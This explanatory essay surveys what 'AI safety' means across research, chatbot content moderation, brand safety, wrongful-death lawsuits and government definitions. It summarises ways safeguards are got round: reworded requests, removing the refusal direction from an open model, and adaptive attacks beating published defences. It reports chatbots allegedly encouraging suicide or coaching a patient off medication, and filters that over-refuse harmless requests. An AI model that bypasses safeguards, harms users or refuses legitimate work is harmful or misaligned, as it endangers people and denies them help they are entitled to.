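Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting as an attempt to get safety researchers talking with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much work on AI safety.

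Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the fields deal with each other. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers avoid the disagreement and continue their technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides share a conference but divide the subject, so that one group handles fairness and the other alignment. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, means stating the disagreements openly and working together on shared problems.

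They looked for such problems in the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found several, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold a system's owners to account when it fails, which is what the refused applicant needs, while safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent the failure. The safety papers still lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, and had almost no methods that involve affected people.

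Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The safety and ethics papers grew more alike over the years, mostly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers. They warn that researchers using AI to polish their prose may have added to the recent convergence by making all abstracts sound alike. Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence that the two fields share aims.

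Researchers' accounts of their own work suggest a slower change. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that research with human participants gives valuable evidence about harm, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less often with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably overstates how willing researchers in general are to cooperate.

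## Chatbot safety: harm to users, content rules and brand protection

At companies that sell chatbots, "safety" usually means controlling what the chatbot says. Under that name, product teams try to keep the chatbot from hurting people, enforce content rules, and protect the company's reputation. The same software often serves all three purposes, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Job | Whom it protects | From what | What would show success |
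|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Users and third parties | Death, injury, fraud, abuse | Fewer people hurt than without the safeguard |
| Enforcing content rules | Readers, and sometimes nobody in particular | Text or images that the rules forbid | Few forbidden answers and few refusals of permitted requests |
| Protecting the brand | The company and its advertisers | Embarrassment, lawsuits, lost business | Fewer scandals, and advertisers who stay |

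Success at preventing harm to users, enforcing content rules or protecting the brand doesn't guarantee success at the other two. A chatbot could persuade a lonely user to stop seeing his doctor without using a forbidden word. A company could go years without a scandal because the people its chatbot hurt never told anyone. Preventing harm is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because the company would need to know what users did after the conversation and what they would have done without the chatbot.

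The teenager's suicide and the weapon recipe are cases of harm. The swearing chatbot breaks a content rule and embarrasses the company, but does the customer no lasting harm. The advertisement beside hateful output is a brand problem. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, quotes a joke that AI safety is about not dying and responsible AI is about "not getting sued".

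### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of which its makers would not want it to repeat. Stamos describes the usual remedy. The company writes down principles for the model's behaviour and filters the worst material, such as child sexual abuse, out of the training text. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces two answers to the same request, people choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The company adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. Anthropic has an AI do the choosing, guided by a written "constitution". This spares people from reading disturbing text, but any gap in the constitution carries over into the model.

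Companies long used this training to teach models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how easily this goes wrong. It compares two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked more bluntly how to light the compound. A person who meant harm could have got the details by using the first wording.

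OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, rewards the model for the safety of its answer. During training, each answer gets two scores from 0 to 1, *s* for how well it follows the safety policy and *h* for how much it helps the user. The reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose someone asks how a dangerous chemical reaction works. A full recipe might score 1 for help and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without quantities 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation.

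Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and did about as well on clearly malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. The graders checked the answers against OpenAI's own policy, so the result shows that the model follows those rules better but doesn't show that fewer people get hurt.

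The rules have moved closer to harm prevention. OpenAI's models used to refuse questions that looked too much like requests for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so the models give a broad overview when asked how car thieves work. Other researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safer alternatives.

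Refusals also last only as long as the company controls the model. Stamos cites a 2024 study which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs refusal. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove the refusals in minutes, and the model keeps its knowledge.

### Screening against a list

Because training is imperfect, companies add classifiers, which are separate programs that label text. One checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot. If the message falls into a forbidden category, the user gets a refusal or, in a crisis, perhaps a helpline number. Otherwise the chatbot writes an answer, and a classifier checks that too before the user sees it.

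*Llama Guard* (2023) describes a classifier of this kind, which needs a list of risks to use as labels and guidelines on what to allow under each. A guideline on weapons might permit a history of gunpowder but forbid the quantities of its ingredients. Classifiers can take a lot of computing power and are far from foolproof. According to Stamos, up to 16% of the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models goes to a program that enforces its policies. He also reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against attempts to trick a model, and that attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

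There is no standard list, but companies' lists resemble one another. MLCommons, an industry consortium, compared its draft with 17 others in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) and found similar categories. For the finished version, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out 12 categories. MLCommons had by then renamed its "AI Safety Benchmark" a "Risk and Reliability Benchmark", although the paper still describes it as a test of AI safety. Sorted by the job each mainly serves, the categories look like this:

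| Job | AILuminate categories |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons; nonviolent crimes; privacy; defamation |
| Enforcing content rules | Hate; sexual content; specialised advice |
| Protecting the company | Intellectual property |

Some of these placements are debatable. Hateful text can hurt people, but a user who asks a chatbot for it in private may be the only person who reads it. Copyright rules protect authors as well as the company those authors might sue. Ghosh and colleagues let developers switch off the sexual-content category because erotic writing may be the purpose of one product but unacceptable in one made for children.

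The list has no category for rudeness. A chatbot that swore at a customer would pass, and so would one that insulted him for his occupation, because the hate category covers only sensitive personal characteristics. The list is therefore weak evidence for the complaint that AI safety now means policing rude words.

Ghosh and colleagues also state that they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. The benchmark turns the eight harm categories into content rules. Its confidential test set has 1,000 prompts for each category, and a panel of AI models decides whether each answer breaks the rules. In the specialised-advice category, an answer about medicine passes if it carries a disclaimer, and the graders are told not to consider whether it is accurate. An answer with a disclaimer could therefore pass even if it gave a dangerously wrong dose, while a correct answer without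 one would fail.

Convenience also affects how the lists are drawn up. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 categories into seven to make a smaller classifier, partly because some are similar to detect. It combines privacy and intellectual property into one category, information that should not leak, although privacy rules protect things like a person's home address and intellectual property rules protect things like a publisher's income.

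### Trust and safety teams

People still have to write the rules and handle what the software misses. On social media, trust and safety teams do this by writing policies, reviewing reports of abuse and responding to emergencies. For years before chatbots became popular, these teams used "safety" mostly for problems such as harassment, pornography and child abuse. When their employers began selling chatbots, they could apply the same terms to the new product. "AI safety" may therefore have broadened partly because two professions already used the word "safety" differently. Nelson counted trust and safety teams among the founders of the broad meaning, and Albergotti reported that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its own.

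Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on her years in such teams, including TikTok's. Early moderators often lacked cultural context, so they removed too much in some places and too little in others. Platforms also took years to set up a shared database for recognising terrorist material. She thinks AI companies could skip much of this learning if they hired people with the relevant experience, such as child-development experts for products that children use. She also contrasts companies that ask how little they can do to avoid liability with those that ask how much harm they can prevent. The first approach protects the company but may not protect anyone else.

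Experience with platform moderation doesn't transfer completely to chatbots. On a platform, a user writes an abusive post and the company decides whether to keep it. A chatbot company built the system that writes the text, so it is responsible for what the system writes as well as for moderating it. Stamos's account of misuse has a similar limit, because he describes misuse as harm by a human who uses AI as a tool. That fits a fraudster with a fake video but not a distressed teenager talking to a chatbot.

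### Brand safety

"Brand safety" comes from advertising. An airline does not want its advertisement beside a report of a plane crash. A newspaper editor could move it, but online, software places most advertisements, often without the advertiser knowing the page. In 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known companies were running beside extremist videos on YouTube, and many advertisers stopped buying space there. Advertisers and platforms formed the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019 and agreed on a list of content unfit for any advertisement. The alliance closed in 2024 after the social network X sued over what it called an illegal boycott.

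In the chatbot business, "brand safety" also refers to the worry that a chatbot will embarrass its owner. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. The term's original meaning, keeping advertisements away from content that could harm the advertiser's reputation, became relevant again when chatbots began to carry advertisements.

OpenAI now publishes brand-safety rules for ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promised to keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics, and out of accounts it believed belonged to children. A later help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, has a section headed "Brand safety" and says some advertisers can name phrases they want to avoid. *Ad policies* (2026) lists two kinds of conversation that should carry no advertisements. "Brand-unsafe contexts" include hate, profanity,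 gambling, political campaigning and discussions of weapons. "Sensitive user contexts" include grief, loneliness and emotional dependence on ChatGPT, where an advertisement might feel intrusive.

The seventh test case, an advertisement beside hateful output, breaks these rules directly. The rules can also apply to harmless conversations. A student may ask how the atomic bomb worked and get an acceptable answer, but the conversation might still be unsuitable for an advertisement because it is about weapons. OpenAI lists suicidal crises as brand-unsafe, and keeping advertisements out of those conversations also protects the user. One rule can therefore protect both brands and users, but each purpose needs different evidence, because advertisers' satisfaction doesn't show whether the person in crisis got help.

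### The Gemini pictures

In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini found that it drew America's founding fathers as Black and put people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player would not always produce the same ethnicity, but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

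In trying to avoid one kind of bias, and perhaps embarrassment, Google had caused another. Nobody was physically hurt, and the failure fits none of the 12 AILuminate categories. But Albergotti reported that people now treated decisions about the ethnicity of generated figures as part of AI safety, and the episode led to an argument about the term. At a meeting of a committee that advised the White House, one attendee worried that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would make AI safety synonymous with what conservatives called "woke AI".

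Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that "the purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd". He said preventing the end of civilisation was obviously different from deciding how many women in headscarves should appear in pictures of car mechanics. He thought the confusion benefited people committed to diversity programmes.

Solana is right that the problems differ, and an expert on one may know nothing about the other. But he gave no evidence that anyone had confused them on purpose. Given the history of trust and safety, a simpler explanation is that Google could call a content policy "safety" out of professional habit. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed that people name the specific problem that worries them, such as deepfakes or openly released models, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

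### The "safety theater" argument

The fear that unpopular filters would discredit other work predates Gemini. In 2022, when image generators were new, some people concerned about extinction argued online that content filters were "safety theater" and that companies were damaging the cause by presenting them as AI safety.

The critics described a company that releases a powerful model, announces that it is safe, and blocks pictures of nudity or famous faces. Users notice that the filter also blocks harmless requests and conclude that the company is protecting itself from lawsuits. If the model were dangerous, a responsible company would have kept it private, especially since others would soon copy it without the filter. Users come to hear "AI safety" as an excuse for censorship, and then dismiss people who use the same words to warn of catastrophe. The critics also feared that filters would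 give false assurance, because a filtered model can still produce the blocked material and the filter may keep outsiders from noticing serious faults.

They wanted companies to admit when a rule was there to limit liability. They also wanted separate names for separate kinds of safety work, and they preferred that companies leave material out of the training data rather than block requests.

Other people who feared extinction disagreed. Some criticised the evidence, which was a few little-read social media posts. One asked who would understand both kinds of safety, dislike filters, sympathise with work on extinction, and still confuse the two. The question is a good one, but the argument doesn't depend on such a person existing. A legislator who understands neither subject could vote against both because his constituents are angry about chatbots.

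Others defended the filters. Users had tricked a Twitter bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats, which suggested that an unfiltered model invited abuse. Newspapers would also blame a company for anything offensive its model produced, so the company had a reason to use filters regardless of what researchers thought. The defenders doubted that filters gave anyone false assurance, and said that researchers working on catastrophic risks did not rely on them.

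A third reply was that learning to stop a model from drawing pornography might teach researchers how to control more dangerous behaviour. According to one participant, a manager on OpenAI's safety team had made the same argument. This is a version of the bridge argument about accidents, and it raises the same doubt about whether the methods would also work on more capable systems. A critic added that companies could do the research without imposing the filters on the public.

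Nobody in the exchange measured the effect, although doing so would be fairly easy. Researchers could show half of a large sample a chatbot that refuses harmless requests "for safety reasons", show the rest one that answers them, and ask everyone how much they support work on catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines used a similar design. The argument is plausible but unproven, and it is much stronger for filters on nudity than for filters that might save a life.

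### Suicide and self-harm

In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. By November 2025 OpenAI faced four wrongful-death suits over claims that it sold a flawed product.

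In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, also sued OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over about three months. They also allege that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it could flag dangerous conversations but alerted nobody. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two more suits against OpenAI the same day. The courts have yet to rule on the allegations.

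The two sides disagree about what kind of safety problem this is. OpenAI's reply to the Raines attributes the death to misuse, the category that trust and safety teams know best. The families attribute it to a defect, like failed brakes in a car. Engineers would find the families' approach familiar, because ISO 21448 requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot at night is easy to foresee. Whether the chatbot caused a particular death is a separate and harder question, since many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using one.

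The cases also show a weakness in testing. AILuminate covers suicide, but it tests one question and one answer at a time. If the Habibs' account is accurate, the danger built up over months of conversation, and many of the individual answers might have passed.

In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died, say ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. OpenAI seems to be protecting itself better than its users, but a flat ban on medical advice would also affect the more than 300 million people who, according to OpenAI,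 ask ChatGPT about health each week, and some of them would be worse off without an answer. Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* notes that no court has established that stopping the medication caused Wan's death.

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states that year. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users they are talking to a machine and having a procedure for crises.

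California then went further with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), the law requires companies to assess risks and, in some cases, to tell parents when a child has threatened self-harm. OpenAI publicly supported it.

New York's newest law, which takes effect in January 2027, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour towards children. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists some of them. A chatbot may not encourage self-harm, urge a child to keep secrets, claim to have feelings or flatter. The list extends from encouraging self-harm to flattery, which Haslam would call vertical creep. The law also forbids a chatbot to use information about a child's mental health from an earlier session. This protects privacy,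 but read literally, it could prevent the chatbot from detecting that a child has been getting worse for weeks.

A trade group quoted in Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) complained of vague language. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several categories were broad or undefined. Supporters of the law called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", applying "AI safety" to a product that children use at home, a meaning equally far from preventing extinction and protecting brands.

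### The weapon recipe under both meanings

The fifth test case, a chatbot that gives a user a working weapon recipe, fits the product meaning and, for some weapons, the catastrophic meaning too. AILuminate lists the illegal manufacture of guns under nonviolent crimes but has a separate category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and large explosives. Instructions for a homemade pistol might lead to a murder, the sort of harm a product team tries to prevent. Instructions for a contagious pathogen could lead to the deaths of far more than the 50 people in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and conceivably enough to threaten humanity.

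The same training and classifiers may have to stop both requests for pistol instructions and requests for pathogen instructions, but the two need very different success rates. Suppose 5,000 people ask for instructions and the safeguards stop 99.9% of the requests, so five people get an answer. If they asked about a pistol, they may have learned little that they could not have found online, but if they asked about a pathogen, one competent person among the five is enough for the safeguards to have failed.

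AILuminate isn't designed to detect that failure. Its prompts imitate naive users and users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but not experts who keep adjusting their attacks. A top grade is therefore reassuring about ordinary customers, but much less reassuring about the expert attackers whom catastrophe researchers fear most. Companies supplement such benchmarks with "uplift" tests, which Stamos describes as measuring how much a model improves a bad actor's abilities. Their results are closer to evidence of harm prevention than a count of forbidden answers is.

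Albergotti mentions research by the Center for AI Safety, which concentrates on catastrophe, and Scale AI, a company that tests commercial models. They found that making a model "unlearn" dangerous material worked better than moderating its answers, which is close to what the critics of safety theater had asked for in 2022. Even these safeguards can annoy people with good reasons to ask. According to Stamos, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both loosened their restrictions on weapons topics after finding that the restrictions had blocked legitimate work.

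## What governments have meant by AI safety

Most official definitions of AI safety come from texts such as ministerial declarations and documents setting up institutes. These can be worded more loosely than laws banning particular chatbot behaviour, which must be specific so that companies know what they may not do. The UK government wrote several such definitions within a few weeks in the autumn of 2023.

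### Two British definitions

In its briefing for the Bletchley Park summit, the UK Government defined AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, economic or of another kind. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's November 2023 plan for a new research body, used nearly the same definition but added "understanding" before "prevention" and "social" to the types of harm.

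All seven test cases fit this definition. Even the advertiser's case fits, because "organisations" are among the possible victims and lost business is an economic harm. The definition sets no minimum severity and lacks the word "unacceptable", on which the engineers' definition depends. The British wording treats safety as something people do about harm and sets no point at which a system counts as safe. This suited the new institute, which, the government wrote, would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one.

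The government defined safety this widely, but in the same document it limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, mostly in the most advanced models. The loan model was therefore an AI safety problem by the government's definition but outside the summit's scope. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to its own plans for domestic regulation, adding that it did not mean to minimise them.

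The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper to inform the summit, came with a notice that it did not represent official policy. The government's online summary of the paper pointed to dangers from misuse, social harms and loss of control. But *Frontier AI* named "the overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, which would permanently deny people now and in future the benefits of the technology. This is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, except that here the loss comes from people turning AI down. By this reasoning, the swearing chatbot matters beyond the irritation it caused, because each such episode could put people off AI, a concern similar to advertisers' worries about brand safety.

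### Tasioulas's complaint

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), John Tasioulas complained that the declaration stretched safety to cover nearly every value. He said it went beyond catastrophe and threats to "life and limb" to include human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He suggested that officials might have quietly accepted that the talk of existential risk had been too restrictive, that this talk might have been a publicity move all along, or that officials might have wanted a politically neutral idea around which different factions could gather.

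The Declaration's text only partly supports Tasioulas's reading. Its opening paragraph calls for AI that is safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which does seem to include other values in safety. But a later sentence lists safety as one of ten matters that governments need to address. Fairness, bias mitigation and the protection of human rights are listed separately, which would be odd if safety already covered them. The Declaration then uses the phrase "particular safety risks" to introduce the most capable models, misuse, problems of control, and harm that could be "even catastrophic". As Tasioulas noticed, the Declaration covers many values. It doesn't clearly call all of them safety, though readers could understandably think it does, since it came out of an event named the AI Safety Summit.

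Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the opposite complaint on the same page. He thought the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the risks of existing systems. Both could be right, since he was talking about the agenda and Tasioulas about the final statement. Amnesty International's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* also criticized the statement. Amnesty welcomed the mention of rights but feared it was lip service, because the governments had not referred to their existing obligations under human rights law. If so, the values that Tasioulas thought too numerous were mostly words rather than commitments.

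Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, thinks AI ethics involves many values that do not reduce to one another, and that safety is an "impoverished" heading for all of them. His best example is a robot judge. In diagnosing cancer, perhaps only accuracy counts, so it hardly matters whether a machine or a doctor does it. A machine that sentences criminals might be less biased and more consistent than a human judge, but many people would still feel that something was missing, because nobody would be accountable or able to feel for the defendant. The British definition, which is entirely about harms, would be hard to apply here, because if the machine gives the same sentence a judge would have given, it is hard to say what harm the defendant has suffered.

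He also objects to talk of safety and existential risk because it encourages people to leave decisions about AI to experts, with little room for ordinary citizens' experience. His 2023 complaint was therefore compatible with wanting governments to protect all the values on the list. He wanted them to do it under other names and by democratic means.

### Britain, America and Nelson's contrast

Alondra Nelson claimed that safety work was always broad. She also told Albergotti that the British had tried to narrow existing work to "technical issues concerning future advanced AI systems", while the American approach stayed broad. Readers can check this contrast against the official texts.

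Of her three terms for the British plan, only "advanced" fits. The institute would look at general-purpose models at the cutting edge, and at narrow systems only if they had a high potential for harm, which might include a very large bank's loan model. "Technical" doesn't fit, because the UK government promised to study psychological effects, impacts on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and proposed research on how personalised assistants trap people in filter bubbles. "Future" doesn't fit well, because the government planned to begin with the most advanced current systems and thought existing harms would probably grow.

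Critics had some reason to expect the UK government to take a narrow view of AI safety. When ministers announced the summit in September 2023, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* warned that a narrowly technical approach to aligning AI with the public good could fail. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, later said the government had been precise in limiting the summit to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. The institute that came out of the summit had a wider brief, though.

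The American texts are less uniform than Nelson's account implies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, concerned "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, so safety was only one of its three stated aims. Its section on safety and security deals largely with powerful models, dangerous weapons and critical infrastructure, while discrimination comes under a separate section on equity and civil rights. The order covers a wide range of harms, as Nelson would expect, but does not put them all under safety.

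The order's three adjectives became a standard phrase. When the British institute opened, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the American one would work with it "in lockstep" towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. This suggests that officials did not think the two countries held opposed ideas of safety, though press releases tend to stress agreement. The American institute belonged to NIST, the federal standards agency, which published the institute's strategic vision in May 2024. Almost anyone in the dispute could accept the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

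The NAIAC, a committee of outside experts that advised the White House, provides better evidence for Nelson. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) states that "AI safety is expansive." The committee counted bias and discrimination alongside biological and nuclear catastrophes. It also included harms from "relatively low-capability automated decision systems", a category that fits the loan model exactly and that the British plan mostly left out. One of its examples, a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians, combines two of the seven test cases. An engineer would record a collision and a scholar of discrimination would record a bias, but they would need each other to deal with the car properly.

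But the committee was giving advice. It urged the US institute to treat safety as an expansive field and not to concentrate on one aspect, which suggests that its members thought the institute might concentrate on one. Albergotti had reported two months earlier that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, so the broad reading also had support inside the government. Nelson's contrast therefore holds for the range of systems but is weak for the range of harms, where the British definition is as broad as any American text and the executive order is more careful than either.

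The governments that met at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The UK government published the interim edition in 2024. The report classes decisions biased by race or gender as malfunctions, a category alongside malicious use. Amodei and colleagues had left discrimination out of their account of accidents. The report also lists unemployment and economic inequality as possible systemic risks, and notes that experts disagree about loss of control.

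The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in 2025. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) quotes its definition of safety, which includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The same report defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

Few of the texts discuss anything like the seven cases directly, so placing the cases takes some judgement.

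| Document | Date | Wording that defines or limits safety | Test cases inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government summit briefing | October 2023 | "prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", then misuse and loss of control only | All seven by the definition; the escaped system and the weapon recipe by the limits |
| UK government discussion paper | October 2023 | Misuse, social harms and loss of control in general-purpose models | Escaped system, weapon recipe and teenager's suicide; the loan model only if the bank used a general-purpose model |
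| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Escaped system and weapon recipe; the loan model under civil rights |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "Particular safety risks" at the frontier | Escaped system and weapon recipe; the loan model under fairness and bias |
| UK government plan for the institute | November 2023 | "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", mainly in advanced systems | All seven by the definition; the escaped system, suicide and weapon recipe by the limits, and arguably the car and the loan model |
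| NAIAC findings | May 2024 | "AI safety is expansive" | Escaped system, car, loan model and weapon recipe, and probably the suicide |
| International AI Safety Report | 2025 | Includes preventing use for "nefarious purposes" | Weapon recipe and escaped system, and probably the suicide |

Every row includes the escaped system and the weapon recipe, the two cases on which the narrow and broad camps come closest to agreeing. Only definitions broad enough to include anything cover the swearing chatbot and the misplaced advertisement, and no government seems to have planned work on either.

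### Why the wording is wide

The Declaration had to suit Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, China and the United States. It mentions sustainable development and help for poorer countries, commends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and allows each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances. Some signatories must have cared about each of these more than others did, and the rest had little reason to object to an extra clause. An exact definition of safety would have been harder to agree on, since it might have ruled out some government's favourite project.

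The word "democracy" doesn't appear in the Declaration, although one of the summit's roundtables, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed risks to society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records its conclusion that frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy". This wording suggests that the meaning of "existential" was broadening too. The likeliest reason for the Declaration's omission is that several signatories are not democracies but could still support safety. This explanation fits Tasioulas's guess about a neutral idea on which factions could agree, but it is inferred from the two texts, not from any account of the drafting.

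Government departments within one country play a similar part. Security services handle weapons, regulators handle discrimination, and employment officials handle retraining. A wide definition includes every department's risks, and a paragraph about scope then settles who will work on them. The British briefing did both on one page. Advisory committees have the same incentive to add concerns. The NAIAC had 23 members, including a co-founder of Anthropic, executives from Google and Nvidia, the head of a trade-union technology institute and several professors, and it heard from 15 outside experts. Members of such a group find it easier to add a colleague's concern to the list than to argue that it belongs elsewhere.

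Broad definitions are also easier to adopt when they aren't binding. The British government called its definitions "working definitions" and admitted that people disagreed about the terms. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. California's legislators were imposing duties on companies, so they had to set a numerical threshold for catastrophe. If a minister had tried to fine a company under the British definition of safety, the company's lawyers could have asked whether one rude reply was a psychological harm, and the definition would not have helped the court answer.

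### From mandate to published tests

The plan for the UK institute defines AI safety to cover every harm from AI, but it restricts the institute to advanced systems and names four priorities for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The institute's later *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gives a similar list. It starts with misuse, meaning whether advanced models make it meaningfully easier for bad actors to do harm, followed by effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute said it had set its priorities after talking to industry and academics, and that testing before release would focus on the areas where it could "add most value".

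The published results contain less about effects on society than that list would suggest. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute warns of LLM dangers* reported that the institute's initial findings did include biased outcomes, along with models that could deceive users and safeguards that basic prompting could bypass. The institute's first test results on particular models, released in May 2024, were about autonomy and misuse. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, none of the five models could carry out long, complex tasks without human supervision, and all remained highly vulnerable to simple tricks for getting round their safeguards. Some produced harmful outputs even without such tricks.

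The plan suggests why. It argued that only governments could run certain national security tests, because these require secret knowledge, and that the institute should do research others would not or could not do. Many people outside government could study bias, and the plan named several British bodies that already did. Timing also mattered. Companies had offered access to their models, and a tester can ask a model about nerve agents before its release. To find out whether the model discriminates in practice, the tester needs records of how employers or landlords have used it, which exist only after release. The plan allowed for this by saying that some evaluations of social effects would rely on usage data and incident reports.

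The American committee, the NAIAC, found the same gap in the field as a whole. It cited a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations tested what a system could do, and only a small share covered how people used it or how it affected society. The committee recommended more funding for the neglected kinds of test. Without that funding, an institute with a broad mandate would have ended up doing the work for which methods already existed.

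Kitsik suggested that when a term expands to cover new kinds of harm, those harms compete for attention, so older work might get less. The limited record from Britain indicates the opposite. The institute's mandate explicitly included bias, but its testing moved towards misuse and autonomy, which are closest to the narrow meaning of AI safety. The wide mandate allowed the institute to study discrimination but reserved no staff or money for it, and a minister could drop the subject without changing the definition.

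### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement published by Parliament, he said the government's approach was based on the principles of national security and protecting citizens from crime. He said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

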